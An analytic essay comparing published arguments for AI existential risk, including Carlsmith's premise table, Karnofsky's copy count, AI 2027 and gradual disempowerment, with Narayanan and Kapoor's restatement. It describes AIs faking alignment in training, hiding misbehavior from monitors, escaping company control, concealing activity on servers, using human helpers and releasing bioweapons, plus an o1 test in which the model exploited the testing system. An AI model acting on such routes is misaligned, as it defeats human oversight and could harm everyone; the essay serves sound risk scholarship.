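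1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human ones and will compete with them.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than humans at both and do not obey, humanity may become the second most powerful species on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem".

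Ngo argues for the goals separately, in his second and third premises, and at greater length than Bostrom does. In his account, the score that developers use in training shapes what the system will want but does not specify it, and the results can surprise them. Many training environments reward the pursuit of goals, and a goal that a system learns on small tasks may grow in scope when the system gets larger ones. For instance, a system rewarded for raising a shop's monthly sales might come to care about sales in general. Developers also struggle to reward exactly what people want, because human desires are complicated and the available tools are crude.

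The fourth premise makes the step from capability to power, which Ngo bases on superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination. He expects interactions among many AIs to matter, because developers can copy a system and the copies can learn from one another. This partly answers the objection that humans owe their power to shared knowledge, since on his account the AIs would share knowledge too.

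Ngo treats speed as something that makes the danger worse, not as a premise. He writes that the fourth premise depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people constrain the systems in use, and how well people cooperate politically and economically. Even a slow takeoff could end badly if the other three went wrong, while tight limits on the systems, the kind of institutional control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might prevent a bad outcome in a fast one.

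Ngo is most confident in the first premise, followed by the fourth, the third and the second, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. So he is more confident that misaligned superintelligent agents would gain control than that superintelligent systems would be agents with large-scale goals. He worries that his reasoning about goals treats AIs too much like people. But he sees no clear alternative, because humans succeeded through their drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence, and predicting what AI will do requires considering its motives.

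Ngo does not think readers need to find the argument probable to take it seriously. Borrowing from Russell, he compares the situation to a message from space announcing that aliens will land within a century. The message might be false and the aliens might be friendly, but people should still prepare. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to probabilities far below 1 percent. If the risk were that small, he thinks the argument would probably contain some basic confusion that should be cleared up first.

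### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident. Their conclusion is conditional. If anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's and an understanding like today's, everyone will die. Their main premises are roughly these:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and cannot choose the goals that result.
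2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it act as though it wants things.
3. What it comes to want will differ from what its developers trained it to do.
4. A superintelligence with such wants would use up what people need to live, and people would lose any fight to stop it.
5. Developers will not get a second try.

They use "grow" to mean that engineers set up a program with billions of adjustable numbers and a procedure that nudges them until the outputs improve. The engineers understand the procedure, but not most of what the numbers end up doing. They also use "wanting" in a modest sense, as when a chess program behaves as though it wants to keep its queen, whether or not it feels anything. Their example is a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target program failed to start because of the testers' mistake. The model found an opening in the system running the test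 and used it to start the target and obtain the secret file. Training that rewards success also rewards this kind of persistence.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the third premise with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, which produced a taste for sugar because sweetness was a good sign of energy-rich food. Humans later invented contraception and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. The analogy shows that a process can select very effectively for one thing and produce creatures that want another. It is a weaker guide to how far the two will diverge, because developers, unlike evolution, inspect their results and change their methods. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers see an AI's behavior but not the wants behind it, and that very few of the things an AI might want would be best achieved by keeping free and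 healthy people around.

The fourth premise moves the argument from capability to power. Someone playing chess against the best program can't predict which moves will beat them, but can be confident of losing. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same holds for a conflict with a superintelligence, which might use technology that people would not understand even if they saw it. The analogy is somewhat weaker than it looks, because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI that wants a bank's money starts without the bank's locks, staff or legal rights.

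*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the objection that an AI has no body by arguing that it can act through people. It can earn or steal money online, pay strangers to run errands, and persuade or blackmail others. It can also send instructions to laboratories and to machines that are already connected to the internet. In the story that takes up the middle of the book, an AI called Sable escapes its company's control, finds money and human helpers in these ways, and eventually releases an engineered disease. Sable's early steps depend on its acting for a long time without being stopped, which the book attributes to its greater intelligence, and they require no new kind of weapon.

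None of the five premises specifies how quickly AI becomes superintelligent. A rapid takeoff would leave less time for warnings, but the argument also works with a slow one if someone builds a superintelligence before anyone learns how to choose its goals. The fifth premise is about the order of events. Engineers usually learn from failures, but here they could study failures only in systems too weak to kill everyone, and the first real test would involve a system strong enough to do so.

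### The argument in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* as a story, told mostly month by month, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival. They do not list premises, but the version of the story that ends in extinction needs these:

1. AI systems take over coding and then AI research, which multiplies the speed of progress.
2. Within about a year, this produces systems that far surpass people at research and then at nearly everything else.
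3. Training does not give the systems the goals that the company intended, and the company cannot be sure of this in time.
4. The company and the government fear losing to China, so they keep going and give the systems more and more authority.
5. Once robots and factories can run without people, the systems have no further reason to cooperate.

AI 2027 gives figures for the first premise. In its story, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Research on algorithms goes only about four times faster, because coding is just one part of the work and experiments still need computing power. By September, a better researcher, Agent-4, has raised that speedup to about fifty times. The scenario already allows for bottlenecks, so critics of the first premise mostly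 have to argue that the bottlenecks are tighter than it assumes.

Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and someone leaks the news. A committee of company executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and in one ending they narrowly vote to do so. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to the company. Agent-5 gives the government excellent advice, and officials come to rely on it. They let it direct a military build-up and a large robot economy because they believe China's AI is doing the same. In 2030 Agent-5 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

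The fourth premise is the step from capability to power. For most of the story, Agent-5 doesn't have to bypass security, because officials grant each new permission for reasons that look good at the time. The premise is therefore a claim about how institutions behave under competition, as well as about how clever the AI is. Agent-5 still needs great ability, because it has to be useful and persuasive enough to overcome suspicions that the public already shares.

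Speed is nearly a premise of this argument. The committee votes under pressure because its lead over China is a matter of months and Agent-4 makes years of progress in that time. If the same events took twenty years, the argument would need another reason for officials to take the risk. A supplement argues separately about the systems' goals. It considers several goals such systems might develop and does not claim to know which is right.

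The whole story is improbable, as any detailed forecast is, but a wrong date or detail would not refute the premises. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but a very small group ends up with enormous power. The two endings diverge at this single vote, so in the scenario the fourth premise depends on a decision that people could make differently.

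## Risk arguments that do not require superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, officials hand power to a system that far surpasses them at nearly everything. Several proponents think people could also lose control to far less capable AI, and some think this could happen without any AI trying to take over. Their arguments do not rely on a sudden jump in capability or on the concept of superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor call incoherent.

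### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote his argument out as a premise chain and gave each premise a probability. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
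- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain by getting and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model an agentic planner, since it may not be choosing its words to achieve anything.

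An APS system needs to excel at only some powerful tasks, so it could be better than anyone at hacking but poor at biology. Carlsmith says that this condition is less demanding than requiring superintelligence, human-level AI or AGI. He acknowledges that the definition therefore includes systems too weak to threaten anyone, and estimates of how likely a catastrophe is should allow for that.

The table abbreviates his premises, which all concern events before 2070. Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, and the last column shows the probabilities multiplied together.

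| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
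| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and would add a percentage point or two for routes that his premises miss. In a note added in May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which he had come to find more likely. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable, and warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

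He is most doubtful about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expects it to be very hard to build a useful APS system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will encounter, and they can limit those situations. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. A system could pass by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody detected the pretense. Developers might also misjudge how well they could control a profitable system, or knowingly take the risk because a competitor had.

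Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises cover the step from capability to power, which he does not treat as automatic. His list of what an APS system could try draws on Bostrom's superpowers and ranges from hacking to manufacturing its own chips. He also names possible obstacles. Whether hacking succeeds depends on the security in place at the time, a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars, a large laboratory is hard to hide, and defenders would have AI too. He points out that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control.

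Because of these obstacles, Carlsmith has to explain why people would not correct the problem in time. He expects early systems to produce "warning shots," such as lying to their operators or breaking out of a test environment. But if developers respond by penalizing lies, a system may only learn to avoid the lies that developers can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting when someone is watching. Fewer incidents could therefore mean either that the systems are safer or that they are better at hiding misbehavior.

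Some companies may also deploy systems they know to be unreliable. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree on the problem in the 1980s, but governments still have not solved it. But he also notes that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have refrained from cloning humans. He gives the fifth premise a 40 percent probability, so he thinks people would more likely than not prevent total loss, even after a trillion dollars of damage.

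Carlsmith distinguishes five ways AI capabilities might take off. The rise might be fast, break with past trends, leave one group far ahead, grow explosively through feedback, or come from a single system improving itself. He assumes none of these, though he thinks a rapid rise would leave less time for correction. His argument also doesn't require one AI to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Many competing AI systems could leave people with little say over their future, just as humans have left chimpanzees with little say over theirs without any single human ruling them.

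### Karnofsky's count of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that a company builds an AI able to do any work a person could do remotely from a computer, and asks how many copies the company could run.

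He takes his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that advanced AI might need. He assumes that training the system takes about 10³⁰ operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power that trained the system could run one copy for 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. If training took a year, the same machines could run all 300 million copies at once. This is because developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, much as developing Windows cost Microsoft far more than it costs someone to run it on a laptop.

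Karnofsky writes that this many copies would be over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they already had.

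The inputs are rough guesses. He assumes that running a copy takes only a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, although he says that using her central assumptions throughout would give even more copies, because training would also need more computing power. The number of copies depends only on how much computing power training takes relative to running a copy. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power and training took the same amount as before, the company could still run 30 million copies, more than ten times the number of people in the American armed forces.

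Karnofsky uses the number only to argue that AIs could defeat humanity if they tried, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and leaves the question of why AIs would want this to other posts. The calculation therefore addresses the step from capability to power, and relies on a large population of AIs instead of superior intellect. It gives no reason to think that AIs will have bad goals, so anyone who uses it to argue for catastrophe also needs something like Carlsmith's third premise.

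A population of copies does not yet have power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because the copies run on a company's machines and the company can switch them off. Karnofsky argues that they could find somewhere safe to run. Like Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, they could use human helpers, who might rent servers for them, or they could disguise their activity on the company's own servers as ordinary work. From there they could develop weapons. He expects people to make this easier by putting AIs in charge of robots, military drones and business decisions, because it is profitable.

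Keeping the number of AIs small might not be safe either. It would leave plenty of computing power available for other uses, and a single escaped AI could use it to run copies of itself. Karnofsky borrows a description of this situation from the researcher Carl Shulman: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Coordination is the weakest part of the argument. Three hundred million AIs would not act as a single force if they pursued different goals or reported one another to their operators. Karnofsky says little about this beyond noting that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. Copies of one model may well share goals, which would make cooperation easier than it is among human conspirators. But a developer could set some copies to watch the rest, and it is unclear whether this monitoring would outweigh the advantage of shared goals.

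The argument allows the number of AIs to grow very fast, because the hardware to run them already exists on the day training ends, but it does not need AI to become smarter quickly. Slow diffusion would delay other firms' reliance on the system, but it would not prevent the developer from running hundreds of millions of copies itself.

### Christiano's account of adoption

In Karnofsky's scenario, widespread use of AI helps systems that already aim to take over. *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes in two parts how widespread use could itself cause people to lose their influence. Christiano assumes that developers have not learned to make AI systems do what their users intend.

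The first part is about measurement. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a score, so it helps most with goals that people can score quickly. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. A police force that used such a system might see real improvements at first, but with enough optimization, the easiest way to improve the figures could be to suppress complaints and hide failures. Christiano expects similar problems elsewhere, with companies raising profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and financial advisers merely convincing investors that their money had done good.

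People would notice some of this and choose better measures. Christiano thinks that improving the measures would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would give that work to AI systems too, which would need measures of their own. Meanwhile people really would be getting richer, and they could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

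In this argument, institutions stop relying on human judgment because AI does better by the measures they use, and people gradually lose the ability to steer them, even if no AI system wants power. Institutions have always been tempted to improve their figures instead of their work, and they have survived. The argument therefore also needs the claim that people will become unable to recognize when the figures are misleading and correct them, which is plausible for some institutions but much less obvious for all of them at once.

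In the second part of the story, AI systems do seek influence. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, a system that wanted influence would have a reason to do well in training. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it plausible that it would do so by default. Once deployed, they would make themselves useful and look harmless, and people would rely on them more.

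Eventually society might depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then start a chain of failures. Influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating because they would have more to gain from the aftermath than from good behavior. Christiano also imagines a quieter version in which military leaders find that their automated forces ignore an order. He adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

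Christiano thinks fast progress makes these problems worse, but he is worried even if people have several years. If progress were extremely fast, AI would not have time to spread through the economy, and he expects the same problems would occur inside an AI laboratory instead. The scenario he describes therefore requires fairly slow progress. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow diffusion gives institutions time to keep control, but in Christiano's scenario institutions may hand over control during that time.

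### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence permanently even if no AI system seeks power. They also think that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Their six claims can be rearranged as these premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
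2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost all of the roles they fill.
3. Competition will push firms, governments and individuals to replace people with it.
4. Systems that no longer need people will drift away from what people want, and problems in one system will spread to the others.
5. People will end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and may not be able to feed themselves.

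The second half of the first premise is the most original part of the argument. States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need drove states to become more inclusive. A government that wants educated workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. It has much less reason to do either if its tax revenue comes from AI companies and it relies on machines for defense.

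Businesses produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did the work, businesses would have less reason to serve people unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. In culture, ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but AIs could keep spreading such an ideology even if it had no healthy human followers left.

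Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain rich through shares or government payments but control a shrinking part of the economy, and a more extreme one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. People might get no warning from their wages. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for some time as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

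In this argument, AI goes from being capable to having power through many ordinary decisions, in which someone gives a task to AI because AI is cheaper or better. The argument would still work if this took several decades. Its premises do not include superintelligence, but they still assume a lot, because they require AI to be capable across an enormous range of tasks. Someone who thinks people will always have valuable work to do can reject the second premise.

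In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once people automate a task, its value drops and workers move on to tasks that machines can't yet do, some of which may not exist today. They write that human labor would not be superfluous even if AI could one day do everything people do now. Kulveit and colleagues agree that automation has worked this way so far, but they think AI may be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may compete for those too. Since both sides accept the history of automation, it can't settle whether AI will follow the same pattern.

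The two sides are closer on human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict oversight to lose to firms that do not. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that if a person had to approve every action of an AI system, the person would usually end up approving actions without real review, or a less safe competitor would win. They prefer lighter methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and expect markets to support these because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. This is a good reason to expect reliable AI but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge, because a company could run very reliably and profitably with almost no human decisions.

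*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts AI risks by their causes and classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream of the AI system, through how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also want most defenses to be downstream. Kulveit and colleagues propose some defenses of this kind, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual loss of control.

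Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks they underestimate how people interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies which profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance could fail this way, but their argument does not establish that it would, and voters who had lost their jobs might be a formidable force while they still had votes. Jedlička expects that resistance could itself lead to major social conflict, perhaps before advanced AI arrives.

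### Decisive and accumulative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss slow harms at the end of the third part of their essay, where they refer to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe (*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024). Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

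Kasirzadeh argues that the harms people usually call ethical or social risks may help cause an existential catastrophe. For example, AI-driven manipulation might reduce people's trust in elections while automation destabilized the economy and cyberattacks became more common. Each of these would make the others harder to deal with, though none would end civilization by itself. A shock that a healthier society could have absorbed might then bring down several systems at once. Kasirzadeh compares this to the frog that stays in slowly heating water.

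The arguments in this section do not divide neatly between Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses. She classes Carlsmith's argument as decisive, but its premises also allow many systems to gain power over years of escalating failures. Christiano's chain of failures after a war or cyberattack looks much like her triggering event, except that AI systems that seek influence are still there afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues also describe slow change, but their argument doesn't require a collapse, because the economy could be growing quickly when people lose the last of their influence over it.

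Narayanan and Kapoor say their shift of emphasis roughly follows Kasirzadeh's distinction, since they care more about slow, systemic harms than about a takeover. The harms they list include mass job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentration of power, the decline of the free press, surveillance and authoritarianism. They think her account still relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

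"AI as Normal Technology" attributes these harms to people and organizations who use AI to advance their own interests, with AI amplifying instabilities that already exist. The paper cites plenty of precedent, including the Industrial Revolution, which brought overcrowded cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation, and provoked socialism and Marxism. That period was terrible for many people, but humanity survived it. Karnofsky, who is much more worried about AI overall, has a similar view of these particular harms. He writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that if unemployment, unrest and propaganda were his biggest concerns about AI, he would probably still be working on global poverty, because civilization came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse.

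The precedent is good evidence against Kasirzadeh's claim that accumulated social harms could cause a permanent collapse, since societies have recovered from very severe harms. It is much weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues. Factory owners in the nineteenth century needed workers, who could therefore strike, and states needed soldiers and taxpayers, who could demand the vote. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will remove this need. If they are right, people in an AI economy would lack the leverage that helped industrial workers improve their conditions.

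## Comparing the restatement with the proponents' premises

Each of the proponents' arguments contains claims that are missing from the restatement's three premises. The table compares the restatement with four of those arguments. Premise numbers follow the lists in the two preceding sections, and "not needed" means that the argument works without the claim, even if its authors believe it.

| | Restatement | Bostrom | Yudkowsky and Soares | Carlsmith | Gradual disempowerment |
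|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Premise 1 | Assumed, as the way to superintelligence | The condition, "if anyone builds it" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
| Superintelligence as a concept | Not needed | Premise 1 | The condition and premise 4 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Agency and planning | Not stated | Assumed | Premise 2 | Part of premise 1 | Not needed |
| Incentives to deploy | Not stated | Not a premise | Not a premise | Premises 2 and 3 | Premise 3 |
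| Misaligned goals | Implied in premise 3 | Premises 2 and 3 | Premises 1 and 3 | Premise 3 | Not needed |
| Gaining power | Premise 2 | Premise 1 | Premise 4 | Premises 4 and 5 | Premises 3 to 5 |
| Speed | No timescale | Needed for one system's decisive lead | Not a premise | Not assumed | Not needed |
| Irreversibility | Not stated | Follows from the decisive lead | Premise 5 | Premises 5 and 6 | Premise 5 |

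*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has an earlier table of this kind, which pairs Carlsmith's premises with a different set of claims, and warns that the two sets are closely related but not identical. The same caution applies here, especially to Bostrom and to Yudkowsky and Soares, because readers have to pick their premises out of whole books.

### Where the match is closest

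The step from capability to power matches Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 more closely than it matches anything in the other arguments. Premise 4 concerns AI power-seeking that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage, and premise 5 concerns that power-seeking growing until humans permanently lose power. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Carlsmith thinks this step can fail.

The restatement matches the premises less closely on how much power is too much. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI from power "significant enough to pose catastrophic risks" and don't say how much that is. Carlsmith has two thresholds, a trillion dollars of damage and an AI takeover, and they are very far apart. He cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States, so the damage in premise 4 could be far smaller than that of Covid-19, which left people in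 control of the world. Institutions might therefore prevent any AI takeover and still fail, more than once, to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster.

The two sides also define power differently. Narayanan and Kapoor define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Carlsmith defines it roughly as anything, such as money or computing power, that helps many kinds of agents reach many kinds of goals. A program that controls a dam's floodgates has a lot of power by the first definition but little by the second, because controlling floodgates is of little use for most goals. Carlsmith's definition helps explain why a system might seek power, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is better suited to estimating how much harm it could do.

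The order of events also differs. In the restatement, AI gains power and then people lose control. In Carlsmith's argument, a system's objectives are already wrong when someone deploys it, and that is why it seeks power. He is much less worried about an AI that has power but doesn't seek any. Such a system could do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allowed, and it would not resist attempts to stop it. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. The restatement covers both kinds of system without distinguishing them.

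### Agency, incentives and goals

Carlsmith sees a 20 percent chance that, even if people can build AI systems that plan and understand the value of power, they won't have strong incentives to do so. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and groups of specialized programs might handle most other tasks. AI could then keep getting more capable, and people could hand over a great deal of work to it, without anyone building a system that sought power. Someone who finds this likely has a reason to doubt the risk that is unrelated to institutional control, but the restatement contains no premise they could reject on that basis. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to hold a related view. In their introduction, they describe AI as a tool and reject the notion of AI as "an agent in determining its future", but they don't include this point in the restatement.

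Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people want tables and manufacturers can only make flammable ones, they have an incentive to make those, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this sort of pressure under arms races, which they treat as a cause of accidents. One of their main examples is self-driving cars, where they think safer companies have done better. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its license and later shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

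Carlsmith agrees that markets punish obviously unsafe products. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and he expects that a house-cleaning robot that killed people's cats would not sell. He worries more about systems that behave well enough to be worth deploying but whose objectives cause trouble later. The history of self-driving cars is good evidence about products with visible faults but weak evidence about these systems, because a car has nothing to gain by driving safely until it has more power and then behaving differently.

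The restatement gives goals the least attention, which makes it easy to confuse two different problems. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs public figures' arguments as premise chains, attributes an objection that confuses them to the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks the case for existential risk contradicts itself. In his view, it describes AI as capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail it. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the paperclip maximizer is more careful, but it also concerns systems that misunderstand what people want.

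Carlsmith's premise 3 does not depend on AI systems misunderstanding people. He expects advanced systems to understand people's wishes, because they will need that understanding to be useful. The difficulty is getting a system to pursue those wishes for their own sake. He imagines developers training sophisticated agents to get bananas. The agents might learn exactly what their trainers mean by good behavior, and behave that way whenever it earned them bananas, while still caring only about bananas. Because these agents have common sense, testing for it would not reveal the problem.

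### Superintelligence, speed and permanence

The objection that superintelligence is an incoherent concept applies to two of the four arguments. The arguments by Bostrom and by Yudkowsky and Soares are about a superintelligence, so their premises would need rewriting if the concept failed, while Carlsmith and Kulveit and colleagues could keep theirs. Critch and Krueger (2020) also argued, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent or even reaching human level. Narayanan and Kapoor's restatement drops the word "superintelligence", which brings it closer to what these proponents had already published.

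Narayanan and Kapoor understandably began with superintelligence, since the first works they cite are Bostrom's 2012 paper and his book. Short summaries of the risk argument also tend to skip over how an AI would gain power. In the version in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, superintelligent systems may have preferences that conflict with human existence, and their superior intelligence gives them the power to act on those preferences. A reader who knew the argument from such summaries could fairly represent the move from capability to power as a single step.

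Critics also tend to assume the arguments all require speed. Jedlička lists Carlsmith with Bostrom among writers who describe AI systems rapidly seizing control, though Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume a rapid rise in capabilities. Bostrom's needs something like speed, to give one system a decisive lead. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI. The restatement has no timescale, so it is fair to the arguments that don't need speed but leaves out something Bostrom's needs.

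The omission of permanence is more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. People lost control but regained it, and new rules then introduced automatic halts to trading. All four of the proponents' arguments, by contrast, end in a loss that people can't undo. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the belief that if anyone activates a superintelligence before solving alignment, people will never be able to regain control or change its goals. The outcome need not be extinction, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and the collapse of civilization as separate cases.

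Whether a loss of control is permanent affects how well resilience, the policy Narayanan and Kapoor favor, answers the argument. Resilience partly means recovering from damage, which is a good response to the kind of failure that happened in 2010. It helps against a permanent loss of control only if it prevents the loss or keeps it from becoming permanent.

### Whether proponents have given up on limiting power

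According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the superintelligence view is pessimistic about keeping capable AI from dangerous power and focuses on alignment instead. This is partly true, since Carlsmith says that alignment research typically concentrates on controlling a system's objectives. But he then spends several pages on two other approaches, limiting what a system can do and limiting the circumstances in which it operates.

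Carlsmith suggests building specialized systems as one way to limit capabilities. A system that was excellent at one kind of scientific research, but poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy, could be much less dangerous than a more general system and about as useful for curing cancer. Developers could also prevent a system from learning new skills during use, so that it could not pass its tests and then learn how to break into bank accounts.

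To explain how circumstances can be limited, Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for the work, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft, without needing to change what Bob wants. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same kind of control for AI, including "least privilege", the computer security rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires.

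Carlsmith accounts for these controls in premise 3, which concerns how a system behaves under whatever monitoring and restrictions its operators impose. His 40 percent estimate for that premise therefore already allows for some of the defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor offer as an alternative to alignment. Bostrom also discussed ways to limit an AI's abilities in his 2014 book, such as confining it or setting tripwires that shut it down, though he saw them mainly as temporary measures.

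Carlsmith worries that such controls won't keep up. If Bob were a better hacker, he might get into the bank account without his employer knowing. Restrictions that work on today's systems may fail on more capable ones, which companies have strong incentives to build. Carlsmith adds that people could use other AI systems to help with security and monitoring, as Narayanan and Kapoor also expect. Both sides think people should try to use controls, but they disagree about whether controls can improve as fast as the systems do.

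Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about both arrows. They don't think anyone knows how to align a superintelligence, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one. The restatement leaves out this option because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that capabilities will keep growing and list only the two arrows as places to intervene. Their description of the other side is roughly fair to Bostrom and half right about Carlsmith. It is wrong about Yudkowsky and Soares, and about Kulveit and colleagues, who think aligned systems could still leave people without influence.

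There is fairly little academic work on the critics' side of this debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that the media sometimes cover criticism of existential-risk concerns extensively, while academics pay it much less attention. It evaluates three arguments from the popular media but came out three months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with different worldviews work on a question together. Such a group could start by trying to agree on a premise chain, which would be an easy way to test whether the diagram is fair.

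### Power that people grant and power that AI takes

The restatement differs most from the proponents' premises on how AI would get power. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly write about power that people grant. In their account, organizations give a system access to important decisions after it has done well at less important ones, and the risks of letting AI complete large tasks alone discourage them from "ceding too much control". Many proponents expect AI to take power that nobody offered, or to accumulate it.

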